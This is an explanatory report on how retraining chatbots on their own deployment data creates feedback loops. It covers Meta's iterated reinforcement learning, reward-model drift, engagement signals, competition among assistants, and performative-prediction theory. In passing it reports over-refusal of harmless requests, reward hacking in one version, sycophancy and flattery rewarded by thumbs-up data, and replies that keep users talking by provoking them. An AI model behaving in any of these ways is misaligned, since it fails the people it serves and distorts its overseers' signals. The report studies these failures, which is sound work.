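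Depth can rise because light users leave. Suppose 500 heavy users each send 40 messages a week over five days, and 500 light users each send 10 messages on one day. If 100 of the light users stop, average messages per active user rise 7%, from 25 to 26.7, even though total messages fall 4%. The loss would show up in breadth, because the average number of active days across all 1,000 users falls from 3 to 2.9. In Meta's tests, the large gains in depth came with gains in breadth, so departures within the week probably don't explain them.

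### Why version 12 failed

The reward model rated version 12 very highly on user traffic, but depth fell. Meta concludes that reinforcement learning had pushed the model towards kinds of reply that the reward model could not judge reliably. The low win rate on internal traffic was a sign that the improvement did not extend beyond the conversations used to train the user-traffic reward model.

Meta then aimed to keep the win rates of later versions below 65%, and ideally near 60%. It reports that versions 13 to 15 stayed within this limit and that engagement recovered. But by its own figures, version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic and the largest gain in breadth of any version. A second reward model, which compares two replies directly, put version 14 at 64.0%, so Meta may have applied the limit to that score. Version 11 was also above 65% and did well.

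Version 12 stands out more clearly in the gap between the two win rates, which was 27 points for that version and at most 11 for any other release. Meta watches for such gaps too, but it can't know how reliable either warning is because it has only one failure to learn from.

### Reward models that fall behind

Meta's reward models were poor at predicting annotators' choices in later data. One trained on comparisons up to September 2024 picked the preferred reply in 61% of the September batch's interactive comparisons, but in only 50% to 51% of those from the next three batches. Guessing would give 50%. Across all the reward models, accuracy on later batches was 50% to 55% for interactive comparisons and about 55% to 62% for fixed conversations.

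The cause appears to have been new kinds of conversation or reply more than a change in the annotators' tastes. The reward model trained on all data up to December 2024 reached 67% on the December interactive batch and still scored 64% on September's. If the annotators had reversed their preferences, learning the new ones should have lowered accuracy on the old batch. Meta also kept its annotator guidelines largely constant. These results don't show whether the users' tastes had changed, because annotators supplied the labels.

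Disagreement between annotators also limits how accurate a reward model can appear. In a separate experiment, Meta asked three annotators to judge each pair. Training raised accuracy from 67% to 71% on pairs where all three agreed. When Meta scored the same model against one annotator chosen at random, accuracy stayed at 59%.

A reward model that falls behind this quickly needs new comparisons of replies from newer chatbot versions in every cycle. Meta also tested the effect of recent prompts by training two copies of one model with reinforcement learning, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and one on prompts from earlier versions' traffic. The copy trained on recent prompts had 10.6% higher depth and 1.6% higher breadth.

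This result gives a company a commercial reason to link deployment and retraining more closely. Meta attributes the advantage to training on conversations similar to those the model will handle. Each prompt contains the whole conversation, including the chatbot's earlier replies, so the benefit could come from users' more recent requests, the newer model's own writing, or both.

### Biases that enter through the prompts

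At one stage, Meta considered concentrating on the prompts whose replies received the lowest average reward, assuming these were the hardest. This would have made roleplay and romance four times as common among the training prompts as in traffic. Those conversations were not necessarily harder, because the reward model gave systematically lower scores to long conversations, and roleplay tends to run long.

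This could have happened even if no user preferred romance. A version trained on four times the usual amount of romance might then have attracted more people who wanted it, increasing romance's share of the next sample. Meta instead chose prompts on which the scores for the model's replies varied widely, since a large spread suggests that the model sometimes answers well and sometimes badly.

In a second experiment, Meta removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not affect the scores. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per reply over 120 steps of reinforcement learning.

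Meta's explanation is that language models imitate the style of the conversation so far. If earlier versions filled their replies with emojis, those replies return in the training prompts, and the new version picks up the habit from them. Correcting the reward model doesn't prevent this. Imitation may not be the only cause, though. Emojis tend to accompany excited wording, so a reward model that scored such wording highly would still encourage emojis indirectly after Meta had deleted them.

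Meta responded by cleaning the prompts as well. It wrote a program to remove overused phrases such as "OMG", which had appeared in about 4% of replies, and reports 60% fewer repetitive phrases in live traffic. It also compared the length, formatting and emoji use of preferred and rejected replies, so that engineers could notice when a superficial feature began to predict the reward. This comparison is a practical way to check whether small biases are growing over many rounds, but it covers only the features engineers have thought to measure.

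### What thumbs-up and continuation reward

In a small study, Meta found that its predictions of thumbs-up and continuation largely agreed with the annotator-based reward model. Their scores rose from version 7 to version 12, so they apparently would not have warned Meta about version 12. Meta also found four biases that made them unsuitable as direct rewards:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and press it on the final answer. A model trained on thumbs-up therefore learns to prefer long answers to questions.
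- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where thanks and good wishes are common, so flattery gets the credit.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs between activities, such as romantic roleplay and image generation. A reward model can predict ratings by recognising the activity without judging the reply.
- A user who is already pleased may approve of whatever comes next, so the reward model learns to read her earlier mood.

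The last two biases make much of the signal useless for choosing between replies to the same message, because those replies share the same activity and earlier mood. The biases could also do harm if a reply can change the activity. For example, a model might raise its predicted rating by steering a casual chat into romance, without writing a better reply. Meta doesn't report that this happened.

A similar ending bias led the Meta chatbot trained on heart reactions to say "bye" more often. Han and colleagues found that their trained chatbots asked about half as many follow-up questions, and that one sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who typed gibberish. The most strongly trained version's average helpfulness score fell by 16%, as measured by a separate reward model. Hearts increased most in roleplay, relationship support and companionship.

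Meta compares the ending bias to the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) names thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a likely contributor. OpenAI had added this data as an extra reward, and believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. But the post doesn't mention ratings clustering at the end of a conversation, so the two companies may have had different problems with the same kind of feedback.

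Rewarding replies that keep the user talking should discourage early farewells, but it can also favor controversial and unfriendly replies. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot, an earlier public chatbot from Meta. They trained a classifier to predict whether the user would write back, then used it to choose among 20 candidate replies. Controversial replies rose from 17% to 24.5% and unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%. Annotators liked the chosen replies no better than the originals. The researchers suspect that some replies kept people talking by provoking them.

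When Pang and colleagues instead rewarded replies likely to draw a joyful response of at least five words, controversial replies fell to 8.5%, and annotators preferred the new replies by 9.5 percentage points. The quality of the replies therefore depends heavily on which reaction a company chooses to predict. The researchers also warn that avoiding controversy could keep a chatbot from discussing serious subjects such as injustice.

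Combining signals can reduce the damage from each. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated users of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*. Selecting replies that users would agree with raised predicted retention almost as much as selecting with a mix of 26 signals. But selecting for signals of this kind also made the simulated users write shorter messages and reveal less, while selecting for long user messages drew out more distress and rumination. Selecting with the mix avoided both problems, and a model trained on those selections improved retention among real users.

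Zhu and colleagues' results also give some support to Meta's decision to use behavioural signals for ranking but not for reinforcement learning. When they applied reinforcement learning to the same mix, replies grew from 116 to 253 words without gaining much content. Ranking can only choose among replies the model already writes, whereas reinforcement learning can move the model towards new replies that exploit flaws in the reward.

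### Does the process correct itself?

Meta calls its process self-correcting because undesirable behaviour that rose in some versions fell again within a few more versions. On internal traffic, for example, the chatbot refused 17% of harmless requests in version 4, 29% in version 5 and 22% in version 7. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions rose from 17.9% to 22.2% in version 5, then fell to 5.8% by version 8.

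People made these corrections. After version 12, Meta changed the annotators' guidelines and the mix of data to reduce emojis. When Meta found that the chatbot was answering Hindi speakers in English, its engineers collected the failures, built training examples from them, and gathered extra comparisons because the reward model favoured English. Failures on a difficult test fell from 75% to 1.5%. Meta says that self-correction depends on thorough monitoring, but retraining on more traffic could have made the Hindi problem worse, since a reward model that favours English would have kept rewarding English replies.

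Corrections can also come late. Meta's published figures for matching the user's language begin with version 13, in January 2025, when the chatbot matched Hindi in 62% of cases. By version 15, it matched Hindi in 86%. Hindi speakers who had stopped using the chatbot before then would have been missing from the traffic Meta sampled.

Other changes did not reverse. The share of replies containing a list rose from 3.9% in version 2 to 13.2% in version 15. The score on MBPP, a test of basic programming, rose to 70.0% in version 8 and then fell to 55.8% by version 14. Meta may not have minded these changes, since it was building a social chatbot, but they suggest that a behaviour returns to its earlier level only if someone decides it should.

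Some of the evidence for self-correction is also inconsistent. Meta describes emoji use as spiking in versions 11 and 12 before returning to normal. In its detailed figures, 16% to 17% of replies in those versions contained emojis, fewer than in the first eight versions, and Meta gives no figures for later versions. It also describes unnecessary refusals on user traffic as falling from over 20% to under 5%, but in the detailed figures they fall from 48.8% in version 9 to 14.9% in version 14, then rise to 20.4%. The numbers may come from different sets of prompts, but Meta doesn't explain the differences.

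Controlled research offers limited support for the claim. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that exploitation of the reward model's errors tended to decrease over successive rounds of new feedback and retraining, although the gains shrank. Restarting each round from the original model was reliable, while models started from other points often failed to recover from early mistakes. Meta's description suggests that the company restarted fine-tuning from Llama 3.1. That would reset the weights, but earlier versions could still influence later ones through saved conversations and selected replies.

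The ChatGPT case shows how much can depend on people overruling the measurements. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update after its offline tests looked good and users in a short, small A/B test seemed to like it. Once staff had examined early usage and feedback, the company judged the model to be worse and began to withdraw it three days after completing the release.

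Meta's tests had a similar limitation, because each lasted one week and compared a new version with the one then in use. They would barely detect an effect that took two months to develop, such as dependence or boredom. The weekly results also can't safely be added up. If every gain had lasted and the gains had multiplied, breadth would have risen by about 21% over the eight releases and depth by about 74%. But some of the gains may have come from novelty, and part of version 13's 19.4% rise in depth may only have made up for version 12. Meta also charts total growth in engagement, but acknowledges that model updates don't account for all of it.

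Meta does not report a long-term holdout cohort, a random group of users kept on an older version for comparison. Without one, its results can't separate the chatbot's effect on the user population from other changes over those months. Suppose each release slowly drew in people who wanted romance and drove away people who wanted jokes. Every weekly test could still show a gain, because both groups would come from the users who remained.

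## How users divide among competing assistants, and what this does to training data

A user who leaves one assistant often moves to another, so the first developer loses her questions and ratings and a competitor collects them. If people choose whichever assistant serves them best, and each developer retrains on data from its own users, small differences between products can grow. For example, a model that is slightly better at code attracts programmers, and their data makes the next version better at code, which attracts more programmers.

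### Why mixed audiences tend to separate

Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, model this process with several groups of users and several services. Let αᵢⱼ be the share of group i's use that goes to service j, and Rᵢ(θⱼ) the group's average loss with that service's model, θⱼ. In the paper's main example, users shift towards services with lower loss:

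αᵢⱼ(t+1) = αᵢⱼ(t) · e^(−γRᵢ(θⱼ)) / Σₖ αᵢₖ(t) · e^(−γRᵢ(θₖ))

The constant γ (gamma) sets how quickly users respond, and the sum makes each group's shares add up to 1. Each service then adjusts its model to lower the average loss of its current users, either taking a small step or retraining completely.

Suppose half of all users want a gentle assistant and half want a blunt one. Two services must each choose a single tone between 0 (gentle) and 1 (blunt), and a user's loss is the squared distance between the tone she gets and the tone she wants. By chance, users who want gentleness start with 55% of their use on the first service, and users who want bluntness start with 45% of theirs there. The rest goes to the second service. Complete retraining sets the two tones at 0.45 and 0.55. With γ = 1, the users then move, the services retrain, and the cycle repeats.

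| Rounds | Gentle group's use on first service | First service's tone | Average loss across actual use | First service's loss if everyone used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 61% | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 73% | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 89% | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 10 | over 99% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Both groups end up with an assistant that suits them, but each service has become much worse for the half of the population that no longer uses it. Its developer would notice only that the loss on its own users' data was falling.

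If both services had started with exactly half of each group, both would have chosen a tone of 0.5 and nobody would have had a reason to move. That balance is unstable, because any slight lead grows by about half in each of the first few rounds.

Dean and colleagues prove that stable outcomes are generally segmented, meaning that each group uses only one service. A group split between two equally good services can't stay split for long. If a few members move to one service, retraining shifts it towards them and improves it for the whole group, which draws in the rest. The exception is when both services are already as good as they could be for the group, so retraining can't give either an advantage. The researchers call this exception fragile because a tiny change in users' needs can upset it.

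The exception may matter more for language models, which can adapt their answers to each user, than for the simple models in the theory. The proof also assumes that each group's needs are fixed, that every service has unlimited data, and that loss is a convex function of the model's parameters (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), which is not true of neural networks.

Segmentation can also leave users worse off than a different division would. Suppose 40% of users want answers of 100 words, 40% want 200 and 20% want 450. Two services would serve them best by writing answers of 150 and 450 words. But if the first service begins with only the people who want 100 words, the services settle at 100 and 283. The people who want 200 words stay with the second service because 283 is closer than 100. The average squared error is then about four times as large as in the best arrangement, yet no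 group would gain by moving. Dean and colleagues compare the problem to clustering, where the result also depends on the starting point.

Competition can still help a minority that a single service would neglect. One simulation used California census data to model three services that predicted commuting times for six racial groups, the smallest with 1.2% of the population. Each group eventually settled on one service. The census data came from real people, but equations determined how the groups chose among services. In another simulation, total loss fell as more services entered the market, although some groups ended up with higher losses than before.

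### Better for its own users, worse for everyone else

*Competing AI* (Ginart, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) examined competition when data are limited. Several identical learning programs each started with a small random sample. Users arrived one at a time and chose a program, which alone received their data, including the correct answer. The researchers varied how well users could tell which programs would be right. At a middle setting, a user was about seven times as likely to choose a given correct program as a given incorrect one.

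When four neural networks competed to recognise five hand postures and users were very well informed, three networks each became good at one posture and the fourth at two, and each did poorly on the others. In a test with income data and eight programs, one program came to specialise in men and another in women. Random differences between the programs' starting samples were enough to make them specialise, though nobody had designed them to.

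Competition lowered the programs' accuracy on the whole population compared with programs that received the same number of randomly chosen users. The loss was greater when users were better informed, but those users got more correct answers because they could pick a specialized program. Retraining could therefore lower a product's score on a general benchmark while raising satisfaction among its own users.

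Users did best with an intermediate number of competitors. In one of the posture tests, quality peaked at 16 programs, because with more programs, each had too small a sample of users to learn from. Dean and colleagues find no such limit because they set aside sampling error. For an assistant with hundreds of millions of users, a shortage of data would probably matter mainly in uncommon languages and specialised tasks.

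A large unbiased starting sample can reduce the effect. For nearest-neighbour programs, which copy the answer from the most similar past example, Ginart and colleagues prove a minimum penalty that shrinks quickly as the starting sample grows. The minimum shrinks more slowly for linear regression. If users always know which regression model is best, the worst-case ratio of average error with k competitors to error without competition is at least 2k/(k + 1). This bound is 1.33 for two competitors and approaches 2 as the number of competitors grows. Pre-training gives language models an enormous starting sample, but it contains little information about which answers a product's future users will prefer.

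Users can also divide for reasons unrelated to quality. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) models users who each follow a fixed preference, such as brand loyalty, with probability τ and otherwise pick the service with the lowest loss. If τ is at least one half, a service can end up arbitrarily bad for the whole population even when one model could have served everybody well. The paper proves this by constructing a market where it happens, so it may not happen in every market. The result shows that assistants' training data could diverge because people chose an assistant for its politics or because their employer had bought it.

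### Comparing what people do with different assistants

People use different AI products for different purposes. Cursor's users write code, while Meta's AI characters attract roleplay and casual chat. ChatGPT's consumer traffic is broader. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that three quarters of conversations concern practical guidance, information or writing, and that coding is a niche activity. The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* puts practical guidance at 28.3% of chats. These differences are not evidence of a feedback loop, because a code editor would attract programmers even if its maker never retrained the model.

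General-purpose assistants offer a better test because they compete for the same requests, but their published statistics often cover different populations. OpenAI's 2025 study included only the Free, Plus and Pro plans and left out business and education subscriptions, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*. *What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that Anthropic's third Economic Index analysed both consumer and business use.

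Two assistants could appear specialised only because reports on their use cover different groups of users. Suppose both assistants have identical users, and coding makes up 5% of consumer requests and 45% of business requests on each. Coding would account for 5% of requests in a report on the first assistant that covered only consumers, but 25% in a report on the second that sampled consumer and business requests equally.

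A task's share of usage also depends on the unit of measurement. If 10 of every 100 conversations concern code and use 20,000 tokens each, while the other 90 use 1,000 each, coding accounts for 10% of conversations and 69% of tokens. Categories also vary between companies. OpenAI counts help with schoolwork as practical guidance, whereas another company might count it as education. A fair comparison would apply the same categories and unit to random samples from each assistant and separate consumer from business traffic.

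Shares also don't show how much data a developer has. *What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that non-work messages grew about eightfold in the year to mid-2025 and work messages more than threefold. Work's share therefore fell even though OpenAI received far more work messages. The lower share could affect training if work and personal requests trained the model toward conflicting behavior, but OpenAI would still have had plenty of work examples.

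Some evidence suggests that a new capability attracts new kinds of request. According to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, multimedia use rose to 7.8% of messages after the company released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. This fits the first step of the loop, but it doesn't establish that those requests would otherwise have gone to a competitor, or that OpenAI used them to train a later model.

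Task shares can't show whether assistants attract people with different politics, professions or tastes in tone, and the protests over GPT-4o's removal don't show how people with different tastes divide among rival products. A survey could ask the same people which assistants they use, what they use each one for, and whether they chose it themselves. The last question would separate lawyers who chose an assistant for its quality from those whose firms require it, since both groups add legal work to the product's traffic.

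### Forces that keep training data similar

People who use several assistants can reduce the separation between them. Suppose that in the tone example everyone splits 40% of their use evenly between the services out of habit, and only the remaining 60% depends on quality. The services then settle at tones of 0.2 and 0.8 instead of 0 and 1. Dean and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a group always gives one service 20% of its use. Their segmentation theorem doesn't apply there because the group never gives all of its use to the best service.

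Using several assistants can also increase the separation. If someone takes code to one assistant and personal questions to another, each developer sees only part of what she does. The groups in Dean's model can be kinds of task as well as kinds of people. In the paper's example, one language model attracts creative tasks while another attracts homework. A survey that counted only how many assistants people use would not show whether they divide their tasks this way.

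Developers also draw much of their other training data from the same sources. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, compiled the disclosed training sources of early language models and found heavy overlap, particularly in web pages, Wikipedia and books. Companies have since disclosed less about their data, so the present overlap is harder to estimate.

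In the tone example, suppose half of every training set is shared data with an equal mix of gentle and blunt answers. The tones then settle at 0.25 and 0.75. Users still separate completely, though more slowly, because one service suits each group slightly better. Shared data can therefore keep models fairly similar while their users divide. Real users might not notice the smaller difference, and would then have less reason to separate.

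Purchased annotation may also make competing companies' training data more alike if they hire similar people and give them similar instructions. It does less to make the prompts alike if the annotators judge replies to conversations from the company's own users, as Meta's annotators did.

A developer can also learn from a rival by sending it prompts and training on the answers. Narang and colleagues call this probing. In a test with census data and five services, one service predicted employment with about 60% accuracy across the whole population. Training partly on its rivals' predictions raised this to about 78%, within one point of the accuracy of a model trained on everyone's data. In another test, accuracy was about 78% with 50 probing queries and 68% with five.

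Probing rivals requires prompts that represent the whole population, which a specialised service may not have. In the main test, the service also knew which rival each type of user preferred, so it could ask the right specialist. Probing still helped when the researchers sent some queries to random rivals. The services were simple classifiers, and the researchers had assigned users' preferences by clustering similar people. Training on another company's outputs is an established practice, though. Narang and colleagues cite Alpaca, an early chatbot trained on answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

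Vu and colleagues tested what happens when models regularly exchange outputs. They fine-tuned three copies of OPT-350m, a small language model from Meta, on separate sets of science or maths questions. In each of 15 later rounds, the models generated text that went into a shared training pool. When half of the training data came from this pool, the models' scores on each task became nearly the same, partly because models improved on tasks they had not originally learned. The generated text answered prompts from all three private datasets, so each model trained on material from the others' specialties. Text scraped from the web might contain much less of what a rival assistant's users ask in private.

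Developers can also pursue the users they lack. OpenAI built Codex to attract programmers and offered a cheap plan to attract people in poorer countries. Companies may also buy data, which could fill gaps, or instead intentionally differentiate their products, which would increase specialisation. Ginart and colleagues note both possibilities but don't include them in their model.

### Models trained on each other's selected outputs

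Ferbach and colleagues proved that, for a single model and fixed preferences, training on outputs that users select raises the average reward. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that this result can change when two models train on each other's outputs.

One experiment used two image generators, the first with simulated users who preferred warm colours and the second with simulated users who preferred cool ones. Each training set was half real images and half selected outputs, some of which came from the other model. Adding 2,000 selected images to the first model's training set of 8,000 then raised the selected share from 50% to 60%.

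The addition improved the first model's score with its own users when no more than 30% of its generated data came from the other model. In a setting with a higher proportion, it lowered the score, apparently because it brought in more images that suited the other model's users. When both models depended heavily on each other, neither produced images its users liked much, and extra selection made little difference. The 30% figure applies to this experiment and shouldn't be used as a safety limit for commercial assistants.

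Zhang and colleagues also argue that selection can backfire even when the selected data initially push a model in the right direction. The change in that model affects the second model, whose outputs then affect the first, and the effect can reverse along the way. Their simplest example has an equilibrium with this property, but it is unconvincing as an account of repeated retraining because retraining would not settle there. With the numbers given, any deviation from the equilibrium along one direction grows by about 64% and changes sign in every cycle. A separate numerical simulation supports the narrower claim that more selection for the first model can lower the second's score when the two are strongly linked.

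Exchanging data has less effect when the models do different jobs. The researchers trained one small language model to summarise long articles and another to paraphrase short texts, then trained each entirely on data from the other's domain. Each model's score on its own task hardly changed, although it improved on the other's kind of text. Training a coding assistant on data from a companionship chatbot might therefore neither help nor harm its coding much.

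### From different use to different training data

Even if two assistants receive very different requests, their developers might train on similar data. If code makes up 60% of one assistant's traffic and 10% of another's, both developers can still sample conversations so that code makes up 30% of their training sets. Meta's cap on conversations from popular characters and its separate sampling of each category tend to reduce such differences. Filtering can also create differences, since two developers with identical traffic would end up with different data if only one discarded roleplay.

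Two assistants' records could differ even if each category of request made up the same share of both. The assistant with more programmers might receive harder coding questions or more ratings from experts. A comparison would therefore have to examine the requests and ratings within each category as well as the categories' shares.

Companies whose products have very different purposes report that some of their training data differ. Cursor says it trains on coding sessions, and Meta says it trains on social conversations. For general-purpose assistants, a difference can only be inferred from how people use them, because the usage reports don't describe training data. The studies by Dean, Ginart, Narang and their colleagues show how users' choices could make training data diverge, but all three simulate those choices.

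A difference between two companies' data at one moment doesn't show that the data are growing further apart. An auditor with access to both companies could test for this by classifying samples of their traffic and training sets in the same way over several releases. If the traffic diverged but the training sets did not, the likely reason would be the developers' sampling or shared data. If both diverged, the auditor would still need to check whether users had moved because of the models or because of price, advertising or an employer's contract.

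## When repeated retraining settles, and whether this holds for language models

In the tone example, two competing services stopped changing once each had one group of users to itself. Both models had become performatively stable, meaning that retraining them on the data their own deployments produced left them unchanged. Since 2020, researchers have proved several theorems about when repeated retraining leads to a stable model. None of the theorems below fully covers a commercial chatbot, but they show which features of a deployment loop help it settle and which keep it changing.

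### A limit on how strongly the data react

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analysed the simplest form of retraining. In each round, a company deploys a model with weights θ (theta), collects the data D(θ) that the deployment produces, and finds the model with the lowest average loss on those data:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θₜ)

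Here D is the distribution map, and ℓ(z; θ) is the loss on one data point z. The theorem depends on three numbers:

- Sensitivity, ε (epsilon), limits how much the data change when the model changes. The distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε‖θ − θ′‖, where ‖θ − θ′‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights. The researchers measure the distance between datasets by how far one would have to move the data points, on average, to turn one dataset into the other.
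- Smoothness, β (beta), limits how abruptly the slope of the loss changes. If either θ or z moves by one unit, the slope with respect to θ changes by at most β.
- Strong convexity, γ (gamma), sets a minimum curvature. As a function of θ, the loss is shaped like a bowl whose slope rises by at least γ per unit. In symbols, ℓ(z; θ) ≥ ℓ(z; θ′) + ∇ℓ(z; θ′)·(θ − θ′) + (γ/2)‖θ − θ′‖², where ∇ℓ is the slope.

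Retraining converges to a single stable model, wherever it starts, if

ε < γ/β

To see why, suppose two models' weights are a distance d apart. The data that result from deploying them are at most εd apart, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most βεd. Each slope rises by at least γ per unit of distance, so the lowest points of the two losses, which are the retrained models, are at most (εβ/γ)d apart. If εβ/γ is less than 1, each round brings any two models closer together, and repeated retraining converges on a single model that further retraining leaves unchanged. If εβ/γ is one half, ten rounds shrink the distance between any two models about a thousandfold.

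Suppose a chatbot always writes answers of θ words. Users get used to what they see, so they want 100 + εθ words, and the loss is the squared difference between the two lengths. For this loss, β and γ are both 2, so retraining settles if ε is below 1. With ε = 0.5, repeated retraining changes the answer length from 100 words to 150, 175 and 187.5, and the length settles at 200. With ε = 1.1, the length goes from 100 to 210, 331 and 464 and keeps growing.

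Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to settle if any one of the assumptions is false. In one example, the loss is yθ, which is a straight line in θ and so has no curvature. θ can be anything from −1 to 1, and deploying θ makes y equal to εθ. Deploying θ = 1 makes y positive, so the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Deploying −1 then makes y negative, so the loss is lowest at 1 again. Retraining flips θ between these two values forever, however small ε is.

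Sudden reactions cause a similar problem. Suppose a chatbot's formality can be anything from 0 to 1, and users want 0 when it is above one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining on the latest data makes the formality alternate between 0 and 1, and no stable model exists. Copilot's early filter caused a jump of this kind at its 15% threshold. Across millions of varied situations, though, such jumps may average out into gradual change.

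If the company retrains the same chatbot on all the data it has collected, the chatbot's formality goes from 0 to 1, then 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, and the swings die away. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that using data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge for a broader class of problems.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) removes the limit on users' reactions by letting a company choose among versions of its model at random. The company uses "no-regret" training, in which the average loss over all rounds approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. A random choice among all the versions produced this way is approximately stable, however users react. But companies normally release their latest version, and the paper's guarantees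 of how quickly this random choice becomes approximately stable cover convex losses, not neural networks.

### Stable models and best models

A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss of any model when each is measured on the data its own deployment produces. A stable model only has to be the best choice for the data that its own deployment produces. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that this makes stability much easier to check. A company can retrain a model on that data and see whether it changes, but to check that the model is optimal, it would have to know what data every other model would produce.

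Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose it comes up heads 70% of the time when the model forecasts 50%, and the chance of heads rises by one percentage point for every four points added to the forecast. The stable forecast is 76.7%, since the coin then comes up heads 76.7% of the time. The forecast with the lowest squared loss is 90%, although heads then comes up only 80% of the time. Its loss is 0.170, compared with 0.179 for the stable forecast, because the higher forecast makes the coin more predictable. Retraining would move the model away from 90%, since only 80% of the flips in its data would be heads.

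"Optimal" therefore doesn't mean best for users. The optimal model might be the one that makes people easiest to predict, which is the concern Krueger and colleagues raised about news recommenders. If the model has little influence on the data, the choice between a stable and an optimal model matters less. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data.

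When a model strongly influences outcomes, it can be accurate about the data it produces and still be a terrible choice to deploy. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a model's forecasts can match outcomes in every group one could define from people's features and forecasts, while its loss after deployment is as high as possible.

A low loss doesn't prove that the outcome is good either. The chatbot that settled at 200 words has a loss of zero, but its answers are twice as long as users wanted before they got used to it.

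### When the model has more influence than quality

Hardt takes a different approach. Instead of assuming that the model has little influence, he assumes that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model at all. His example is a video site that predicts how long people will watch each video. Watch time depends partly on the video's quality and partly on the prediction, because the site displays videos with high predictions more prominently. The average outcome is

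a·f* + b·f

where f* is the stable signal (here, quality), f is the deployed model's prediction, and a and b are their strengths. The site trains the next model on squared loss plus a penalty δf², which discourages large predictions. Such a penalty is a form of regularisation. The new prediction is

f′ = (a·f* + b·f) / (1 + δ)

If the model predicts a·f*/(1 + δ − b), retraining leaves its prediction unchanged. Each round multiplies the difference between the model's prediction and this value by b/(1 + δ), so retraining settles if b is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ.

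Suppose video A has quality 1 and video B has quality 0.5, but the first model predicts 0 for A and 1 for B. The table gives later predictions for A and B, in that order, with a = 0.1.

| Retraining rounds | b = 0.9, δ = 0 | b = 1.2, δ = 0 | b = 1.2, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| 5 | 0.41 and 0.80 | 0.74 and 2.9 | 0.22 and 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.65 and 0.67 | 2.6 and 7.5 | 0.30 and 0.26 |
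| 20 | 0.88 and 0.56 | 18.7 and 47.7 | 0.33 and 0.18 |
| 40 | 0.99 and 0.51 | 734 and 1,837 | 0.33 and 0.17 |

With b = 0.9, the model's influence is nine times that of quality, yet the error falls by 10% a round and the predictions approach the true quality. With b = 1.2 and no penalty, the predictions grow without limit, and the worse video stays ahead. Adding a penalty of 0.5 makes the predictions settle at a third of the true quality, with the distance to those final values shrinking by 20% a round. The site then ranks the videos correctly but underestimates their quality.

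A site that needs only the ranking can instead rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that this works for any positive b, unless the first model's predictions are exactly opposite to the signal. The results of retraining can also stop depending on the starting point while users' reactions keep changing, although retraining may then not settle at a single point.

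The ranking can go wrong permanently if the model influences some items more than others. Suppose one kind of answer has quality 1 and b = 0.5, while another has quality 0.5 and b = 0.9. With a = 0.1 and no penalty, their ratings settle at 0.2 and 0.5, so the worse answer ranks higher. This could happen with an assistant if what users got used to from earlier versions affects their ratings of some answers more than others.

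The example with b = 1.2 and no penalty also has a stable point, at −0.5 times the true quality. If the site predicted those values, its influence would make them come true, and it would rank the worst video first. This point meets the definition of stability even though ordinary retraining moves away from it.

### Fresh data and growing data pools

Hardt applies the same idea to language models that predict the next token. Suppose a share 1 − λ (lambda) of each training set is fresh data that the model has not influenced, and the rest is the current model's own output. If training reproduces the mix perfectly, then

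Pₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)P* + λPₜ

Here Pₜ is the model's probability for each possible next token, and P* is the corresponding probability in the fresh data. Each round multiplies the error by λ. With 10% fresh data, the error falls by 10% a round and takes 22 rounds to fall by 90%.

The original error gradually disappears even if the fresh share of the training data shrinks over time, as long as the sum of the shares grows without limit. This happens if half of the first training set is fresh, then a third of the second, a quarter of the third, and so on. If the shares are instead a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth, and so on, half of the error remains permanently. With no fresh data, the model doesn't change.

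The error shrinks much more slowly if the company adds each round's data to a growing pool and trains on the whole pool. Suppose it starts with 100 units of data, then adds 10 fresh units and 90 generated ones each round. After 22 rounds, 76% of the original error remains, and halving it takes about 1,500 rounds. Training on only the newest batch would halve the error in seven rounds. Keeping old data therefore steadies a loop that overreacts, as in the formality example, but it also preserves the mistakes of earlier versions.

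The share of fresh data also has to stay large enough for each kind of request. A training set with 10% fresh data overall might have 20% for factual questions and almost none for relationship advice. The model would then lose its factual errors quickly but keep most of its habits in giving relationship advice. Hardt's result for growing pools requires fresh and generated data to cover the same mix of contexts, where a context is everything the model reads before it predicts the next token.

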